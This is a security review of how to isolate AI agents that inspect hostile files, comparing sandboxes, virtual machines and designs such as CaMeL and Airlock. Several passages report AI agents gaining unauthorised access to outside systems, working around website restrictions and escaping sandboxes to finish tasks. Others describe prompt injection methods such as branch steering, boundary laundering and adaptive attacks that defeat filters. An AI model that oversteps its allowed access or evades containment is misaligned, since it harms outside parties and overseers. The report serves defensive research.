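No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and none needed to, because the policy already allowed the connections. No attacker had taken over the agents, which were pursuing the task AISI had set. The people at risk were strangers, and the four outcomes this report uses to judge whether a sandbox protects its user don't cover them. Malware laboratories block outgoing traffic partly to protect such people.

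The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI discovered it when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no dedicated live monitoring of the test. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used more detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

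Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of the incident and no longer is. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. It has since resumed most of its evaluations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states the principle behind these changes, which is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

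AISI knew that its agents were online, but agents can also be connected by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed the relevant records.

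The isolation was external in that the agent could not change this boundary. But nobody had checked well enough that the boundary existed. The false instruction may have made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent internal tests found no case in which a model had broken through the company's own sandbox software to reach outside resources. Models had used several configuration mistakes, but without compromising any system outside the sandbox. Anthropic has added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

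In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. Cutting the connection removes the need to choose which addresses to trust, but it also prevents the agent from checking the payment page linked from the invoice.

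Governments have also begun to publish advice. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes voluntary US guidance on strengthening the sandboxes used in AI tests. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends short-lived credentials and emergency shutdown procedures that staff have tested. The Australian guidance does not cover agents in everyday use, but both recommendations would make sense for an office agent that reads hostile files.

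### Research systems that separate the agent from its rules

Researchers have built many systems to confine agents or check their requests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that all the enforcement systems assumed an honest policy author and did not address mistakes in the policy. The incidents at AISI and Anthropic suggest that this omission is serious.

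Common policies can be poor. In one of the papers, researchers took 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code and used a language model to look for ways around them, confirming each bypass by running it in a sandbox. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed. Moving such a list to a remote machine would keep the agent from editing it, but would not fix its gaps.

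Other systems report encouraging results:

- **IsolateGPT** separates an agent's third-party components and lets them communicate only through defined interfaces with permissions. The extra running cost was under 30% for most of the requests tested.
- **The Open Agent Passport** checks each tool call against a policy before the tool runs. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to zero, provided the checking software itself remained intact.
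- **DeltaBox** saves and restores an agent's environment within a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed. This could make it practical to start afresh after every suspicious file.

The zero is impressive, but blocking every tool call would also achieve it, so readers also need to know how much legitimate work the policy allowed. Restoring a saved environment cannot recall data that the agent has already sent.

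Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, including Nvidia's NemoClaw, a "wrapper" that runs an existing agent inside a protected environment. Wrappers take this approach because adding security to the agent itself is difficult and easy to get wrong. In all four agents, including NemoClaw, the software that controlled file access had the same privileges as the software that processed incoming text. A protected environment can keep an attacker away from the host, but it does not by itself separate the parts of the agent inside it.

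*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running the agent and its tools in one virtual machine and a supervisor that holds the rules and credentials in another. Special processor features protect each machine's memory from the other and from the host.

The agent's machine has no network connection or storage of its own. To save a file or contact the supplier's server, the agent sends a request to the second machine. The supervisor there checks the request against the user's policy, supplies a credential if one is needed, carries out the request and logs it.

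The design is meant for cases where an attacker may control everything in the agent's machine, including its kernel. The rules should still apply because they are enforced outside that machine. Airlock also treats the host as potentially hostile, so the rules and credentials would remain protected even if an attacker escaped to it. In a conventional design, the supervising software often runs on the host, where such an attacker may be able to alter the rules or read the credentials.

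The supervisor's log could also let companies see some of the activity that an ordinary virtual machine hides from them. It records the agent's file and network requests, but not everything the agent computes. Even if an attacker later took over the supervisor's machine, an outside ledger would make changes to earlier entries detectable.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock's effect on performance using a small development board. File performance and the delay for short network messages worsened by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. That would hardly matter for one invoice, but could slow an agent that moves large files. These tests measured speed, and the argument that Airlock is secure relies mainly on analysis of its design. The prototype is built for Arm processors, and supporting AMD and Intel would require those companies' cooperation.

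Airlock comes much closer than most agents to Anderson's reference monitor, because the agent cannot change or bypass the rules. It does less well on the requirement that the monitor be small, because users must still trust the supervisor's entire kernel, the policy software, the firmware and the processor. Abdollahi and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent will use approved services properly or answer correctly. Airlock would therefore not necessarily stop a leak like Cowork's, and it would not prevent a false verdict.

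### Comparing the arrangements

No published study appears to directly compare a self-run sandbox, an external container and an external virtual machine. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. The table below combines evidence from different products, models and tests, so it supports only a rough comparison.

External isolation helps most clearly after an attacker has taken over the agent, because the agent still cannot widen its own access. Against hostile code, the type of barrier may matter more than who runs it, and a well-configured virtual machine that the harness starts could be stronger than an external container.

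| Outcome | Self-run sandbox | External container | External virtual machine |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Host compromise | It blocks many direct attacks, but the agent may get an exception, and flaws in Codex and Cursor let agents write outside their projects | The agent cannot get an exception, but the container usually shares the host's kernel, and ChatMate escaped from one in Microsoft's cloud | It adds a separate kernel and a hypervisor, but a specialised model escaped from ordinary virtual machines three times |
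| Agent takeover | It does not prevent a takeover, and the agent may then widen the sandbox or use a tool outside it | It does not prevent a takeover, and the agent may still misuse connected accounts, but it cannot widen the container's limits | It does not prevent a takeover, but in Cowork's first version the agent could reach only two of the laptop's folders unless the user added connectors |
| Data leak | By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read most of the laptop but have no approved addresses to send data to | It keeps the laptop's other files out of reach, but a past conversation leaked from Claude's chat sandbox through an approved address | It exposes only shared folders, but files from one leaked through Anthropic's own service before the fix |
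| False verdict | It gives almost no protection, because the agent still reads the attacker's text | It gives almost no protection, for the same reason | It makes running the file safer, which can provide better evidence, but malware may detect the virtual machine and stay quiet |

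## How should an agent's inspection of a hostile file be set up?

Isolation enforced from outside the agent protects well against hostile code, but it does not control what the agent may do with the text extracted from the file. The procedure below addresses both problems for the supplier's invoice. It assumes a company that can run a small inspection service, so that neither the agent nor the user's laptop opens the file.

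| Step | Outcomes it reduces | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1. An outside service puts the file in a new virtual machine with no credentials and no outgoing network | Host compromise, data leak | An exploit could escape the virtual machine | Setup, updates and a wait while the machine starts |
| 2. A model with no powerful tools reads what the analysis programs extract | Agent takeover | The model can still believe false text | Less freedom to follow up clues |
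| 3. Ordinary software authorises any action the model proposes | Agent takeover, host compromise, data leak | The list of permitted actions may be too generous | Someone has to write and maintain the list |
| 4. Findings leave in fixed fields, marked as untrusted | Takeover of other agents, data leak | A field can hold a false value | Less detail in the report |
| 5. The service destroys the machine | Host compromise and data leaks in later inspections | It cannot recall data that has already left | A fresh start for every file |
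| 6. A person or independent evidence confirms any verdict that matters | False verdict | The person can make mistakes too | Staff time |

No published study appears to test this whole sequence, so the case for it rests on evidence about the separate steps.

### Receiving the file

The user forwards the email to the service without opening the attached invoice. The service starts a virtual machine from a clean copy, puts the invoice in it and runs the analysis programs there. If the virtual machine or its network block fails to start, the inspection stops.

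The service should open the invoice in a second virtual machine to see what the file does. Otherwise, code that runs when the invoice opens could falsify the other programs' results.

Companies can easily assume that such an environment is locked down when it isn't. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. One product let users build their own agents, and the container that ran those agents' code could contact any outside address, held certificates and details of internal services, and kept data from earlier runs. The service should therefore check its own settings, for instance by trying to connect to the internet from each new machine before loading the file onto it.

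The virtual machine has no network, so the model runs outside it and the service sends the extracted text to the model. A remote model provider therefore still receives the invoice's contents.

### Separating the reader from the actor

The second step builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes dividing the work of an agent that handles private data between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores the quarantined model's answers under labels. The privileged model can then have the controller display "summary 1" without reading the summary itself.

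The privileged model may directly see only answers chosen from a fixed list. Software can confirm that such an answer exactly matches a permitted value, so it cannot contain an instruction.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it made assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that let untrusted text through would undo the protection. The design also could not protect a user who pasted hostile text into the request.

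In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in it. Suppose the user asks an assistant to pay an invoice. The privileged model correctly plans to get the account number and then make the payment. But the quarantined model supplies the number, and hidden text in the invoice can make it supply a thief's, so the assistant pays the thief even though it follows its plan exactly.

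The researchers' answer was a system called CaMeL, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, both explain. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, before it sees any data.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever it needs a value from untrusted text.
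3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the tags.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. The system can also ask the user.

In the payment example, the account number would carry a tag showing that it came from the invoice. A policy could block payment to any account whose number came only from a document. But someone has to write that policy, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that maintaining policies and answering approval requests burdens users.

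Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, put both designs into a wider family. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to approach this:

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What hostile text can still do |
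| :- | :- | :- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns a restricted answer | Make the answer about that file wrong |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted values only by label | Make those values false |
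| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Make values false, unless a policy blocks their use |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Act through any other text that remains |

Map-reduce fits the invoice best. A separate model reads each attachment and chooses one of "harmful", "suspicious", "nothing found" or "unable to decide". A hostile invoice can then corrupt its own result but not the inspection of the next supplier's file.

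### How much useful work does CaMeL lose?

Later tests agree that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but also prevents a lot of ordinary work. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tried it on banking, messaging and travel tasks. Their attacks adapted to each defence over six rounds:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
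| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The tradeoff varies widely by model. CaMeL blocked attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-4o-mini more than half the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced useful work by 30 percentage points while stopping attacks that rarely succeeded anyway.

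CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as it did with an undefended agent, which would make the model bill nearly three times as high.

Stronger models seem to lose less task success when they use CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which several agents share a job. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

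Much of the loss occurs because the privileged model must write its program before it sees any results, so it cannot change the plan when something unexpected turns up. This is a serious handicap in open-ended malware analysis, where one file may unpack into another and the next test depends on what the last one found. A first inspection of an invoice is much more predictable. A person can write the steps once, test them and reuse them for every attachment, so the loss should be smaller than in these benchmarks.

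### What CaMeL's successors add

Some newer systems try to preserve more ordinary work. ROPE (2026) accepts a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if the value can be traced back to the user. With GPT-4o-mini, it reduced ordinary task completion by about 7 points, compared with 40 for CaMeL, but 4.4% of Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded. Several of those researchers also developed ROPE, so an outside test would be useful. The system in *SecureClaw* (2026) completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in that comparison, and SecureClaw stopped slightly fewer.

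Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with many branches to cover what might appear on the screen. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. They also identified an attack called branch steering, in which false information makes the agent follow a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. For example, a fake cookie notice can get the agent to click an advertisement.

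Branch steering matters for the invoice because it needs no injected instruction. If the plan releases the file whenever the reader labels it safe, whoever wrote the invoice only has to get the reader to apply that label. So no branch should release the file based on the reader's verdict alone.

CaMeLoT can check whether a plan follows rules of this kind before any tool runs. It converts the planned program into a map of every path the program could take, then tests whether a rule holds on all of them. One of its examples forbids an agent from disconnecting a computer from the network without the incident-response team's approval. An inspection service could similarly require every path to end by destroying the virtual machine. When a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns the path that breaks it so that the planner can try again. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

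### Why labels and filters are not enough

It would be much easier to give one model all the tools, label the invoice as untrusted and filter out suspicious text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether defences like these survive an attacker who adapts to them. It covered 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden answers. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them.

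The researchers attacked the 12 defences with automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They bypassed all 12, most of them with success rates above 90%. Fixed attacks had succeeded about 1% of the time against one defence, which marks text so that the model can tell instructions from data, but the researchers' attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Three of the four filters they tested let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. On a smaller set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

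These attackers had far more help than a typical invoice fraudster. They had plenty of computing power, and the search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. Ma and colleagues told their attacker only whether each attempt had worked. Even so, PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let through 28% of the adapted ones. It also cut the share of ordinary work completed from 66.7% to 43.9%.

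As Ma and colleagues point out, Nasr and colleagues did not test any defence that limits what the agent can do. Their results are therefore evidence against using labels and filters as the main protection, but not against CaMeL's approach. Labels and filters are still worth adding because they stop crude attacks.

The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, but in 54.2% when the user let the content determine the action. "Classify this attachment" is therefore a safer request than "deal with this attachment".

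### Authorising the next action

The reader may need more evidence, for example from a file embedded in the invoice. It should request this from ordinary software that the invoice's text cannot influence, like the check that denied every unsafe request in Santos-Grueiro's experiment.

The software should offer named operations, such as "extract embedded files", with fixed limits on size and time. A list of approved shell commands is much weaker. Eykholt and colleagues tested an assistant that handled bug reports and could run only approved commands. Some of those commands could start other programs, which let the testers take control of the container.

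The same assistant started work when a developer tagged a bug report, and its makers treated the tag as consent to everything that followed. The testers hid instructions that looked like blank space on the page but reached the model in full. A person who approves an action should therefore see exactly what the model received.

### Getting the findings out

The reader's report needs only a few fields: a verdict from the fixed list, the supplier's name, the amount, the account number, references to the evidence and whether the analysis finished. Software rejects a report with missing fields or values in the wrong format. It shows accepted reports as plain text, with no active links or images.

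Fixed fields still contain the invoice author's claims, which can be given more authority when one agent passes them to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without additional policies on data. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction, which the first two agents correctly treated as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

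The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, at least one user request will expose any such system that has more than one agent and an untrusted source to the problem. Their fix gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output. On a benchmark with 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. These attacks didn't adapt to the defense, so an attacker who does adapt might succeed more often.

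For the invoice, the account number should reach the payments agent through the data channel, still marked as unconfirmed.

### Destroying the machine and deciding

Once the report is out, the service deletes the virtual machine and its storage. It should do the same after a crash or timeout. Before deleting the machine, it saves an encrypted copy of the invoice and the logs outside it, because investigators may need them if the verdict is wrong. Any agent that later reads those logs needs the same precautions.

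A "harmful" verdict can block the file immediately. Before anyone opens the original or pays the supplier, someone should call the supplier on a number the company already had. For a new supplier, the number has to come from somewhere other than the invoice or the email. As an invented example, suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month, and 50 come from new suppliers or contain new bank details. Checking those 50 at ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours a month. Many companies could afford that, and one wrongly paid invoice could easily cost more.

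### What if the malware needs a network?

The strictest version of this procedure, which uses a machine with no network, can make malware look harmless if the malware waits for its author's server before acting.

The service can give the sample a simulated internet, as malware laboratories do, and record its attempts to look up and contact addresses. This is often enough for an invoice, since opening one should rarely trigger a connection to an unfamiliar server. The document reader may make its own connections, for instance to check for updates, so the service should open a harmless document in the same way and compare the connections.

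A simulator can't supply what only the real server has, such as the attacker's next commands or the rest of the malware. A sample may also do nothing unless it receives a particular reply.

Analysts can then allow a connection through a gateway outside the virtual machine. The gateway permits one address for a few minutes, limits how much data can leave and records everything. A person should approve each connection because it may alert the file's author or harm someone else. Only the machine holding the sample gets the connection, not the agent, because agents with open internet access took unauthorised actions in the UK AISI incident. The server may be offline or may reply only to the intended victims, so a lack of response is still only weak evidence that the file is safe.

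How much this matters depends on what the user needs. A security team tracing an attack may have to see the malware's next stage, and can justify the time and risk. An accounts department needs to know whether to pay. A phone call answers that better than any network test, so a verdict of "unable to decide" is still useful there.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept a similar loss. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, and suggest asking which narrower agents can do useful work safely.

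### When is a self-run sandbox reasonable?

Most of an agent's work does not involve hostile files, and this procedure would be excessive for much of it. A self-run sandbox is reasonable when a developer works on the company's own code, on a machine without valuable secrets, and can undo the agent's changes. It starts faster than a virtual machine, and the developer can usually judge whether to let a command run outside it.

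The machine should hold no valuable secrets even when the code is trusted, because the agent itself may misbehave. Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Such an escape can do much less damage if the machine holds no secrets.

A sandbox that the agent runs itself is a poor choice as the only barrier when a stranger wrote the file or repository, when the machine holds passwords or customer data, or when the agent can use the user's email or bank account. The same is true if the agent works unattended and can approve its own exceptions, or if the user cannot judge the commands the agent proposes.

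A sandbox that the agent runs itself can still be useful as an inner layer. If the whole agent runs in a disposable virtual machine with no secrets, the sandbox can stop many mistakes before they reach the virtual machine's boundary.

Someone without an inspection service can call the supplier before opening anything. If they still need to examine the file, they can use a fresh virtual machine with no network, shared folders or shared clipboard. An agent with access to their email and documents should not take part in the inspection.
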